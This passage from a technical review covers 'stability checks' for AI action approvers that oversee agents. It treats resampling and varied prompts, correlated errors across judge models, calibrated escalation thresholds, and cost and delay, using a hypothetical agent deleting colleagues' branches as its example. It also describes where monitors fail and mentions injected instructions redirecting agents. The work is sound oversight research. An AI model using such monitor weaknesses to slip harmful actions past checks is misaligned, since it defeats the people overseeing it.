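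An action approver could use the same idea, with separate queries about whether the user authorised the branch deletion, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it affects other people's work. Each query directs the model to something it might overlook when answering the others.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also supports varying the prompt. It compared votes across five wordings, across models, and across both, and found votes across wordings the most reliable. But it didn't compare them with the same number of repeats of one wording, and it notes that some of the benefit may come simply from judging repeatedly. Its method also assumes that verdicts under different wordings are independent given the right answer, which it says may not hold for a single model.

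The study also tested ways to combine the five verdicts. On three datasets, counting a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed gave correlations with human scores of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. Averaging all five scores gave 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Using the majority score where there was one and the average elsewhere gave 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52. On two of the datasets, the advantage over plain averaging disappeared once the contested cases, those without a majority, were included. Counting only majority scores is therefore more useful for a stability check, which is supposed to set contested cases aside, than for a benchmark, which needs a score for every case.

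Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, found a similar pattern on three sets of yes/no questions. Voting across one model's answers to different framings of a question was more accurate than voting across different models' answers. The vote across models usually scored between the best and worst of those models.

More variation doesn't always give better results for the same amount of compute. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), resampling with an unchanged prompt solved more programming problems for the same number of prompt tokens than adding typos or splitting the text into different tokens. But that test rewarded finding one working solution, so the result may not apply to a stability check, which is meant to find one good reason to doubt an approval.

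Many errors also persist when the prompt is reworded. The 53 students in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet on 28 per cent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question. Usually only two or three students tested the same question, so more prompts might have lowered that figure.

Ding found a different weakness by shuffling the answer options on 48 questions and drawing 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56 per cent of the questions. Resampling in a fixed order can miss this weakness, just as it misses a judge's position bias.

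### How many mistakes do models share?

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

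Studies of judges often convert correlation into an effective number of votes:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, five judges provide as much statistical information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can never provide more than two independent ones would. The formula describes how precise an average of the votes is, not how likely a wrong approval is to survive.

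*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
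| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading commercial models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Changing the model family usually makes errors more independent, but not always. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family helped more than changing the prompt. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues compared judges built on the same model but given different prompts with judges built on different models, and found that the same-model judges shared fewer errors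 on one dataset and more on another.

Kohli also reworded the prompt and raised the temperature, and neither changed the effective number of votes. But all nine judges got the same wording each time, so the test doesn't show what happens when each judge gets a different one.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the Llama model is five times as large and may have answered more of the questions correctly. The questions also had many possible wrong answers, and the models' errors counted as overlapping only if they matched. But an approver can only allow or block, so two approvers that misinterpret the branch request in different ways may still both allow the deletion.

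Different models can also choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

### Voting and vetoing are different

Correlated errors are especially damaging to majority votes. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8 per cent, but on two other datasets the best member scored higher.

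A strict stability check accepts an approval only if every model agrees, so adding a model cannot let more wrong approvals through. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. Requiring all 15 to agree would therefore have accepted wrong answers on at most 1.6 per cent of them, but it would also have escalated every question that only the weakest model got wrong.

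In Kohli's results, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 28 per cent of items overall, but on only 9.1 per cent of those where all nine judges agreed. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, so a check that required unanimity would have escalated the other 681. People also disagree about many of these items, so an approver with clearer cases might escalate a smaller share.

The best second model isn't necessarily the one whose errors are most independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and small open ones. But the leading models GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and the small ones about 34 per cent. These averages allow a rough estimate of what each kind of second judge would do with 1,000 verdicts from a leading model:

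| Second judge | Wrong verdicts it disputes, out of 80 | Right verdicts it disputes, out of 920 | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 | 32 | 5.1% |
| A small open model | 44 | 304 | 5.5% |

The small model catches more errors but also flags almost ten times as many correct verdicts, and the verdicts it doesn't flag are slightly less accurate. It might still be worth using if missing an error would be very harmful and reviewers have plenty of time. Otherwise, the second model should be about as capable as the first.

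### Does a second model find errors that repetition misses?

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared drawing ten answers from one model with drawing two answers from each of five models of similar size, using disagreement to predict which answers were wrong. Averaged over the models, the mixed set had a higher AUROC on all ten datasets. The gain was largest, at 0.15, on questions that required information from several documents.

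The mixed set was particularly useful for detecting confident errors. Among the 5 per cent of answers that a model repeated most consistently, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. The gains were smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers, because models can disagree without any being wrong. They were also small on TruthfulQA, perhaps because several models share the misconceptions it tests.

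A second model can assess the first model's answer without answering the question itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable the first model's answer was according to a second model. In 14 of 15 comparisons on school mathematics problems, this measure was better than the first model's own uncertainty for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model.

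Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activations. They combined the classifier's score with one based on the first model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the first model's activations alone gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small second model raised this to 0.836 when it came from the same series and 0.845 when it was a Llama model. Adding a large one raised it to 0.869 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In this test, the second model's size mattered more than its family. The method needs labelled examples and both models' activations, and companies that sell access to their models rarely provide activations.

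*Jagged Judges* compared ways to predict, with little compute, which verdicts would change when someone argued with the judge. Agreement among nine models had an average correlation of 0.59 with how often verdicts held. The correlation was 0.42 for repeating the question and 0.37 for reordering the arguments. This supports using several models to find contested cases, but their disagreement predicts unstable verdicts rather than wrong ones. The comparison may also understate how well repeating the question can work, because the repeats used temperature zero wherever possible and seldom changed a verdict.

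### Matching the variation to the error

| Why the approver wrongly allows the deletion | What is most likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| The case is close to the boundary, and chance decides the verdict | Resampling at a temperature above zero |
| The verdict depends on phrasing, layout or the order of the rules | Rewording, reformatting or reordering |
| The approver overlooks that colleagues share the server | Separate questions about authorisation, reversibility and who is affected |
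| This model has learned that "clean up" includes remote branches | A comparably capable model from another family |
| Most models have learned the same thing | None of these variations; someone has to ask the user |

A builder can't know in advance which kind of error a case contains, so it makes sense to mix the variations. With five queries, four could go to the main approver, each with a different wording, order or question, and the fifth could go to another capable model. Varying the prompts also captures some of the chance variation that resampling would, especially at a temperature above zero, so the builder has little reason to use several queries on exact repeats.

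These studies tested question answering and judging rather than the approval of agents' actions, so the best mix for an action approver may differ. A builder can find that mix by testing variations on the same kind of labelled sample used to measure how often right and wrong approvals flip. A variation is worth adding if it flips wrong approvals that the existing queries don't, without flipping too many right ones.

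## How should the threshold for escalation be set?

A stability check with five queries can require between one and five approvals. To choose a threshold, a builder can run the check on cases that people have already labelled and see how often the accepted approvals were wrong at each threshold. But luck can make a lenient threshold look safe in a small sample, so the choice needs a margin for error.

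### Accepting only confident verdicts

Jung and colleagues call this approach selective evaluation. For each case *x*, a judge gives a verdict *f*(*x*) and a confidence score *c*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The system accepts the verdict if *c*(*x*) ≥ λ and abstains otherwise. In a stability check, *c*(*x*) is the share of approvals, *A*/*n*, and λ is *k*/*n*. Jung and colleagues took their scores from Simulated Annotators, which averages a judge's probabilities over several sets of examples.

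They look for a threshold that satisfies

P(*f*(*x*) is right | *c*(*x*) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the error rate that the user will tolerate among accepted verdicts, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produces a threshold that exceeds this limit.

Simpler rules exceed the limit much more often. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent agreement with people on the TL;DR summaries and split the data at random into calibration and test cases 1,000 times. Accepting every GPT-4-turbo verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 met the target in only 42 per cent of runs. Choosing the lowest threshold with an error rate below 10 per cent on the calibration cases met it in 47.5 per cent. A figure of roughly half is expected, because the observed error rate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

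### Fixed-sequence testing

Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing, a method from the statistics of clinical trials:

1. Choose α and δ, and list the possible thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted calibration cases, *m*, and the wrong verdicts among them, *w*.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the largest *R* for which P(Bin(*m*, *R*) ≤ *w*) ≥ δ, where Bin(*m*, *R*) is the number of mistakes in *m* independent cases if each has a probability *R* of being wrong.
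4. If the bound is at most α, the threshold passes. Move to the next one and repeat.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose a builder has 500 labelled requests, queries an action approver five times about each, and sets both α and δ to 10 per cent. The table gives hypothetical results.

| Approvals required | Requests accepted | Wrong approvals | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
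|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.0% | Pass |
| 4 of 5 | 360 | 27 | 7.5% | 9.6% | Pass |
| 3 of 5 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.1% | Fail |

The builder should require four approvals. With three, the observed error rate is still below 10 per cent, but a true rate of 11.1 per cent would produce 36 or fewer mistakes one time in ten.

Testing many thresholds normally makes it more likely that a bad one, with a true error rate above α, will pass by luck. Fixing the order and stopping at the first failure prevents this. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

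The strictest threshold can pass only if it also accepts enough cases. With α and δ at 10 per cent, it must accept at least 22, even if none of them is wrong.

### From cheap judges to strong ones

Jung and colleagues extend the test to a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to stronger judges. They calibrate the cheapest judge first, remove the calibration cases it accepts, and calibrate the next judge on what remains. With three judges, each test uses δ/3 instead of δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's error rate does. The chance of that is at most δ/3 + δ/3 + δ/3 = δ.

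For the TL;DR summaries, the cascade went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. With 500 calibration cases, a target agreement of 90 per cent and δ at 10 per cent, it accepted 55.7 per cent of cases on average and met the target in 90.8 per cent of runs. The two weaker judges supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts. The cascade left the other 44.3 per cent undecided, and an overseer would have to send those to a person.

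A lower target leaves fewer cases undecided. Jung and colleagues aimed for 85 per cent agreement on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. The cascade accepted 63.2 per cent of cases and met the target in 91 per cent of runs. The judges are obsolete, but the same procedure works with newer ones. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends it to choices among several answers by making a shortlist, then either picking one answer or abstaining.

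### When confidence ranks cases badly

Fixed-sequence testing accepts the most cases when the error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls. If an early threshold lets in a cluster of confident mistakes, the test stops and never reaches later thresholds that might have been acceptable. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that judges' agreement with people doesn't always rise with confidence, even when Simulated Annotators is used to estimate that confidence.

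Their remedy is to train a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. The judge compares the same two answers many times, with different example judgements in its prompt, and the network turns the resulting probabilities into one score. During training, the network receives pairs of cases. In case *i* the judge agreed with people, and in case *j* it didn't. The network is penalised whenever

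*C*(*i*) < *C*(*j*) + γ

where *C* is the confidence score and γ is a margin. A wide margin separates right verdicts from wrong ones more clearly, but it may be impossible to achieve when the human labels are noisy. The training process therefore adjusts γ as well as the network.

Jin and colleagues tested the score in a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, with target agreement set to 85 per cent and δ to 10 per cent. They used four datasets, including HH-RLHF, which records people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

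| Dataset | Accepted, Simulated Annotators | Runs that met the target | Accepted, trained score | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The trained score did better on every dataset, although it needed about 3,000 extra training examples for each. At least 90 per cent of runs should have met the target, but on two datasets far fewer did with either score.

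Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that rank cases badly, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the thresholds are fixed in advance and the calibration and test cases come from the same source, a bad ranking should reduce the number of accepted cases, but the guarantee should still hold. Chance variation in the test cases can lower the measured success rate somewhat, but it is very unlikely to explain the result for the judges' ordinary probabilities, where 58.6 per cent of HH-RLHF cases were accepted and the target was missed in all 1,000 runs. A builder should therefore test the chosen threshold on labelled cases that weren't used to choose it.

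### Looking for evidence before asking a person

An overseer may be uncertain because it lacks a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this with judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct:

1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. The system accepts it if the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold.
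2. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. Otherwise, it abstains and flags the case for a person. The experiments counted these cases as undecided and didn't include the human review.

The method chooses the pair of thresholds that accepts the most cases while keeping the binomial upper bound on the error rate below a set limit, α. With a limit of 20 per cent, adding the search step raised the share of verdicts that Qwen3-8B could settle from 7 to 82 per cent on the NQ-Open question set, and from 5 to 74 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

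Badshah and colleagues attribute this gain to the evidence, because asking the judge to review its own verdict without new evidence raised the HotpotQA figure only to 7 per cent. But the figure reached 57 per cent in another of their controls, which used the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. Much of the gain on HotpotQA therefore seems to come from the change of prompt.

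The guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because the binomial bound holds for any one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, while the method searches many pairs and keeps the best. A strict correction for that search cut the share of accepted cases from 74 to 30 per cent on HotpotQA and from 82 to 5 per cent on NQ-Open. Badshah and colleagues used the uncorrected thresholds in their main experiments, where average error rates stayed within the limit. A stability check has only a few settings, which a builder can test in a fixed order without this correction.

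An action approver could gather evidence by running read-only commands. Before escalating the branch deletion, it could check whether the branches have already been merged and whether colleagues have used them recently. The answers would show how much damage the deletion might do, but not whether the user meant the shared server.

### How many labelled cases does it take?

When none of the *m* accepted calibration cases is wrong, the upper bound is easy to calculate. An overseer with a true error rate of *R* gets all *m* cases right with probability (1 − *R*)ᵐ, and the bound is the value of *R* that makes this equal to δ. Showing that the error rate is at most α therefore takes

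*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

accepted cases. The table uses 90 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.1.

| Error rate to rule out | Accepted cases needed with no mistakes | With one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 22 | 38 |
| Above 1% | 230 | 388 |
| Above 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 3,900 |
| Above 0.01% | about 23,000 | about 39,000 |

The builder has to label more than 230 cases, because the check won't accept all of them. If it accepts 55.7 per cent, as Jung and colleagues' cascade did, the builder needs to label about 413 cases to get 230 accepted ones.

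A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. SCOPE, the earlier method from Badshah and colleagues, limits the error rate only on average over the calibration samples a builder might have drawn. Each correct verdict that the threshold accepts adds α, the error limit, to a running total, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and the final total must be at least 1. With no mistakes, a 1 per cent limit requires 100 accepted cases and a 0.1 per cent limit requires 1,000.

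With a 10 per cent limit, SCOPE's average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent, depending on the judge and dataset. A threshold set from a single calibration sample can have a higher error rate than the average. In one test in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), a threshold calibrated on 112 videos flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless videos instead of the intended 1 per cent. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues suggest using the stronger guarantee when a single violation would be costly and there are enough calibration cases.

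Rare harms make calibration much harder. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. An approver that allows everything is wrong in 0.1 per cent of its approvals, so it satisfies a 1 per cent limit without checking anything. A useful limit might be 0.01 per cent, but confirming that an approver meets it takes about 23,000 approvals without a mistake.

The builder could instead limit the share of harmful requests that get through. To show that this share is at most 1 per cent, the builder must test the check on 230 harmful requests, and it must stop all of them. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests is harmful, finding that many means labelling about 230,000 requests. Writing harmful requests for the test takes much less work, but the guarantee then applies only to requests like those.

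Repeated sampling has a similar limit. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output that a model produces once in a million attempts, and that ten samples per prompt would almost never reveal.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The error limit applies to accepted cases as a group, so an approver could meet a 1 per cent limit and still be unreliable on requests like the branch deletion. If deletions make up 2 per cent of approvals and a fifth of them are wrong, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. Calibrating deletions separately would solve this, but would require at least 230 accepted deletions to support the same limit.

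Calibration also assumes that future cases will resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues departed mildly from this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another, and the cascade still met its target in more than 90 per cent of runs. Other changes matter more. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set guard models' thresholds to flag 1 per cent of the harmless prompts in one collection, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent in another. Replacing the overseer or the agent it checks can also invalidate the threshold, so the builder should recalibrate after either change.

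Weighting the calibration cases can help if the builder knows how the mix of cases has changed. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an action approver for agents that operate phones. If an app accounts for 2 per cent of the calibration cases but 10 per cent of current use, the method can count each of that app's cases five times. Weighting can't make up for kinds of action missing from the calibration set, and it doesn't help against an adversary who looks for inputs that the overseer confidently gets wrong.

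The meaning of a 1 per cent limit also depends on its denominator. The table uses the earlier log of 1,000 requests. The stability check accepted 900 of them, including 4 of the 40 harmful ones, and escalated the other 100.

| What the limit applies to | Result in the log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 4 of 900, or 0.4% | Jung and colleagues |
| Share of all proposed actions that are harmful and go ahead | 4 of 1,000, or 0.4% | Feng and colleagues |
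| Share of harmful requests that get approved | 4 of 40, or 10% | Schirmer and colleagues' "missed detection risk" |
| Share of harmless requests that get escalated | 64 of 960, or 6.7% | Schirmer and colleagues' "false alarm risk" |

This check would satisfy a 1 per cent limit on wrong approvals even though it let through one harmful request in ten. The choice of denominator can mislead researchers too. Feng and colleagues' formula divides by all proposed actions, yet they say that a 1 per cent budget keeps harmful actions to at most 1 per cent of those the agent carries out on its own. If the approver allows only half of the proposed actions, up to 2 per cent of the actions carried out could be harmful.

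Limiting the rate of harmful actions can also be inadequate for long tasks, because an agent may take many actions and a single harmful one can cause serious damage. If each of 50 actions has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 4.9 per cent. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent. One method kept the rate of harmful steps below its limit, but at three of four settings, as many runs included a harmful event as with no safeguard. Yu and colleagues instead limit the share of runs in which anything harmful happens before the safeguard stops the agent.

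### Weighing false approvals against false refusals

With the same overseer and the same confidence score, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated email classifiers to limit how often they flagged legitimate messages. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share of legitimate messages flagged fell from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of bad messages caught also fell, from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent, so about twice as many got through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

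Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, given the results of the stability check. Let *C*ₐ be the cost of a false approval, *C*ᵣ the cost of a false refusal and *C*ₑ the cost of an escalation. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

- approve: *p* × *C*ₐ
- refuse: (1 − *p*) × *C*ᵣ
- escalate: *C*ₑ

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. When *C*ₑ is small compared with *C*ₐ and *C*ᵣ, this means approving if *p* is below *C*ₑ/*C*ₐ, refusing if *p* is above 1 − *C*ₑ/*C*ᵣ, and escalating in between. This is a version of Chow's rule with separate losses for wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, *C*ₑ must include the expected loss from them.

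Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a review, 5 to a false refusal, and 20 to a false approval of an action that is easy to undo. The approver should then approve when *p* is below 5 per cent, refuse when it is above 80 per cent, and escalate otherwise. If wrongly approving the deletion of colleagues' branches has a loss of 1,000, the limit for approval falls to 0.1 per cent while the limit for refusal stays the same.

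*Safety Sentry* (2026) describes an approver that chooses among the same three options. The paper argues that approvers limited to "safe" and "unsafe" tend to interrupt agents too often because they treat a minor risk like a destructive command.

The number of approvals to require can also depend on how the harm from a wrong approval compares with the burden of a review. In the earlier sample of 500 requests, requiring four approvals instead of five spares the reviewer 60 cases but lets through 12 more wrong approvals. That is worthwhile only if preventing one wrong approval is worth less than avoiding five reviews. The fixed-sequence test allowed the four-approval rule because the rule met the 10 per cent limit, and did not take this trade-off into account.

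Even the five-approval rule accepts 15 wrong approvals out of 300, or one in 20. If a wrong approval is worse than having to do 20 reviews, it would be better to review all 300 requests than to accept them automatically. Deleting colleagues' work could easily be that bad. To justify approving such deletions automatically with an error limit of 0.1 per cent, a builder would need about 2,300 accepted deletions without a mistake. Few builders will have that many, so it makes more sense to ask the user before any deletion they didn't explicitly request on a shared server.

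## What does the check cost in computing and delay?

A check with five queries takes up to five times as much computing as a single verdict. If every query has to approve, the check can stop at the first refusal, but stopping early saves least on stable approvals, which make up most of the cases an action approver handles.

### Stopping at the first refusal

Suppose the approver allows a request with probability *p* on each query, and the queries are independent. The first query always takes place. The second takes place only if the first approved, which has probability *p*. The third takes place only if the first two approved, which has probability *p*², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of calls:

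*E* = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ) / (1 − *p*)

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) uses a similar sum for the opposite rule, which stops at the first acceptance. The table gives the expected number of calls for three ways of running a check with up to five queries.

| Chance of approval per call | All five must approve, one call at a time | All five must approve, one call and then four at once | Four of five must approve, one call at a time |
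|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.80 | 4.92 | 4.07 |
| 90% | 4.10 | 4.60 | 4.25 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.40 | 2.22 |

Suppose the approver in the earlier log of 960 harmless and 40 harmful requests allows each harmless request on 98 per cent of queries and each harmful one on 10 per cent. Stopping at the first refusal then cuts the total from 5,000 calls to about 4,660, or only 7 per cent. Requiring four approvals out of five saves more calls on stable approvals, because the check can stop after four, but lets more wrong approvals through.

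Computing may cost less than human review. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a verdict at one cent or less from an AI judge and $5 from a person, so sending one more case in 100 to a person costs at least as much as querying the judge five times on every case.

### Running the queries at the same time

Stopping early means waiting for each verdict before asking for the next, which adds delay. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to test models, notes that adaptive tests also take longer because their rounds run in sequence.

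Suppose a call takes three seconds and an agent takes 50 harmless actions. One query per action adds two and a half minutes to the task. Running five queries one after another, with early stopping, adds about 12 minutes. Running all five at once cuts the delay to roughly two and a half minutes, although each approval has to wait for the slowest query. If 5 per cent of calls are unusually slow, 23 per cent of checks will include at least one slow call.

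A builder can compromise by making one call first and, if it returns an approval, making the other four at once. This takes at most two rounds, and on stable approvals it uses only slightly more calls than a fully sequential check.

Stopping runs early can also save computation when judges reason at length. *MARS* (2026) describes a method that reads intermediate answers from several parallel runs and halts them once the majority has stayed the same for a set number of readings. A strict stability check could cancel the remaining runs as soon as one run refuses approval.

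### Paying for a long prompt only once

Five verdicts can cost less than five times as much as one. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) requested eight verdicts on the same prompt in a single request, so they paid for the input once and for the output eight times. With GPT-5.4, eight verdicts cost 5.0 times as much as one.

Their test items were short. The saving could be larger for an action approver, because its prompt may contain a long list of rules and the agent's history, while its verdict takes a few words. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 tokens, each verdict and its explanation have 200, and an output token costs six times as much as an input token, as it did for GPT-5.4. Five verdicts from one request would then cost about 1.4 times as much as one.

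Some providers charge less when a prompt opens with the same text as a recent one. Exact repeats qualify for this discount, but they are the least varied kind of check. A builder who wants more variety can keep the rules and history at the start and change only the question at the end. This would allow separate questions about authorisation and reversibility, but reordering the rules would lose most of the discount.

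### How many repeats are enough?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how quickly repeated votes settle. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The study then drew smaller random sets of these votes and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6 per cent of the time, three votes matched about 90 per cent of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95 per cent.

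In the study's summary, this number rises to 15 for questions with unstable verdicts, but in its detailed results 15 votes reach only 90 per cent on those questions, and even 50 are too few for 95 per cent. Instability was concentrated in 15 of the 29 questions, where an average of 23.6 per cent of votes went against the majority, compared with 2.9 per cent on the other 14. Some of this variation may come from position bias, because the study shuffled the order of the answers between trials.

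These figures show how many votes are needed to recover the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. A stability check instead tests whether the verdict varies at all. If an approver refuses a request on 14 per cent of queries, five queries will include at least one refusal only 53 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 20 queries.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

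Adaptive sampling keeps drawing answers until one has a clear enough lead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out a common stopping rule. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the votes for the two leading answers, and let θ be the leader's true share. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, its distribution given the votes is Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1). Sampling stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold, such as 95 per cent.

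After *v* approvals and no refusals, that probability is 1 − 0.5ᵛ⁺¹. Four approvals in a row bring it to 96.9 per cent, so the rule stops. But they show only that the approver is more likely to approve than refuse. It takes 58 approvals in a row to show, at the same confidence threshold, that the approver would approve at least 95 per cent of the time. A rule designed for majority votes therefore stops far too early to establish that an approval is stable.

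Checking the votes after every call also makes it more likely that a run of votes will look convincing by chance at some point. *CITE* (2026) presents a test that keeps the risk of certifying the wrong answer as the leading one below a chosen limit, no matter when sampling stops.

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of declining to answer. The method tracks the gap between the shares of the two leading answers. If the gap is clearly large, it stops after a run of identical answers. Otherwise it spends the remaining budget on a majority vote, or declines if that budget looks too small to settle the matter. A system could escalate the cases in which the method declines.

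On 80 problems from GSM8K, the practical version of the method, which has no formal guarantee, drew about 6.2 samples per problem, 22.3 per cent fewer than a fixed eight, and declined 18.8 per cent of the problems. When the leading answer has 90 per cent of the probability and its rival has 10, the guaranteed version needs between 92 and 199 samples to certify the answer, depending on how one calculates the bound. With a split of 70 to 30, it needs at least 1,600. These figures allow for up to ten possible answers, so a yes/no verdict might need somewhat fewer, but still too many to check one command.

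Adaptive sampling is more useful for auditing an overseer across many cases. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, stopped sampling once the estimated score was precise enough. In nine test evaluations, each with about 200 items and ten planned attempts per item, this cut attempts by 57 to 97 per cent and changed scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The method samples more cautiously when success is very rare, and auditors need similar caution when looking for rare false approvals.

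*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested adaptive sampling, which selects which response to rate again, on two judges that rated 100 responses. Adaptive sampling matched the final accuracy of rating every response equally often with 81 to 88 per cent fewer calls, although the study simulated the calls from the judges' known score distributions.

### Predicting which cases need another call

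*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses a small text classifier to decide whether to query the judge again. The classifier uses the judge's prompt and the item to predict whether the first verdict will match the consensus verdict across five wordings of the prompt. If it predicts a match, the first verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge receives the other wordings.

On 73,925 test cases, the classifier caught 85 per cent of those that needed more calls and missed 15 per cent. Where the first verdict did match the consensus, it avoided further calls 69 per cent of the time. The study calculates that this reduces five calls to

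0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 = 1.99

where 4.25 is the average number of calls when the classifier asks for more. But this calculation treats every first verdict as if it matched the consensus. On rating tasks, only 44 per cent did. Including the others raises the average to about three calls.

The savings also came with worse performance on the hardest cases, where the five wordings produced no consensus and a stability check most needs to escalate. On these cases, the study's performance score was 65 per cent with the classifier and 79 per cent with all five wordings.

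RoBERTa would probably suit the check better than the chosen classifier, DeBERTa, because it appears to miss fewer unstable cases. A missed case can lead to a wrong approval, whereas an unnecessary call costs a little money. In a smaller comparison, DeBERTa avoided further calls on 85.4 per cent of stable cases and RoBERTa on 84.5 per cent, but their balanced accuracies imply that RoBERTa caught about 98 per cent of unstable cases and DeBERTa only 82 per cent.

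An action approver may not need a classifier. It could rule once on every action and repeat the query only when it approves one that is hard to undo, such as the branch deletion. If 2 per cent of actions are hard to undo, a five-query check raises the average to at most 1.08 calls per action.

### Reading confidence from inside the judge

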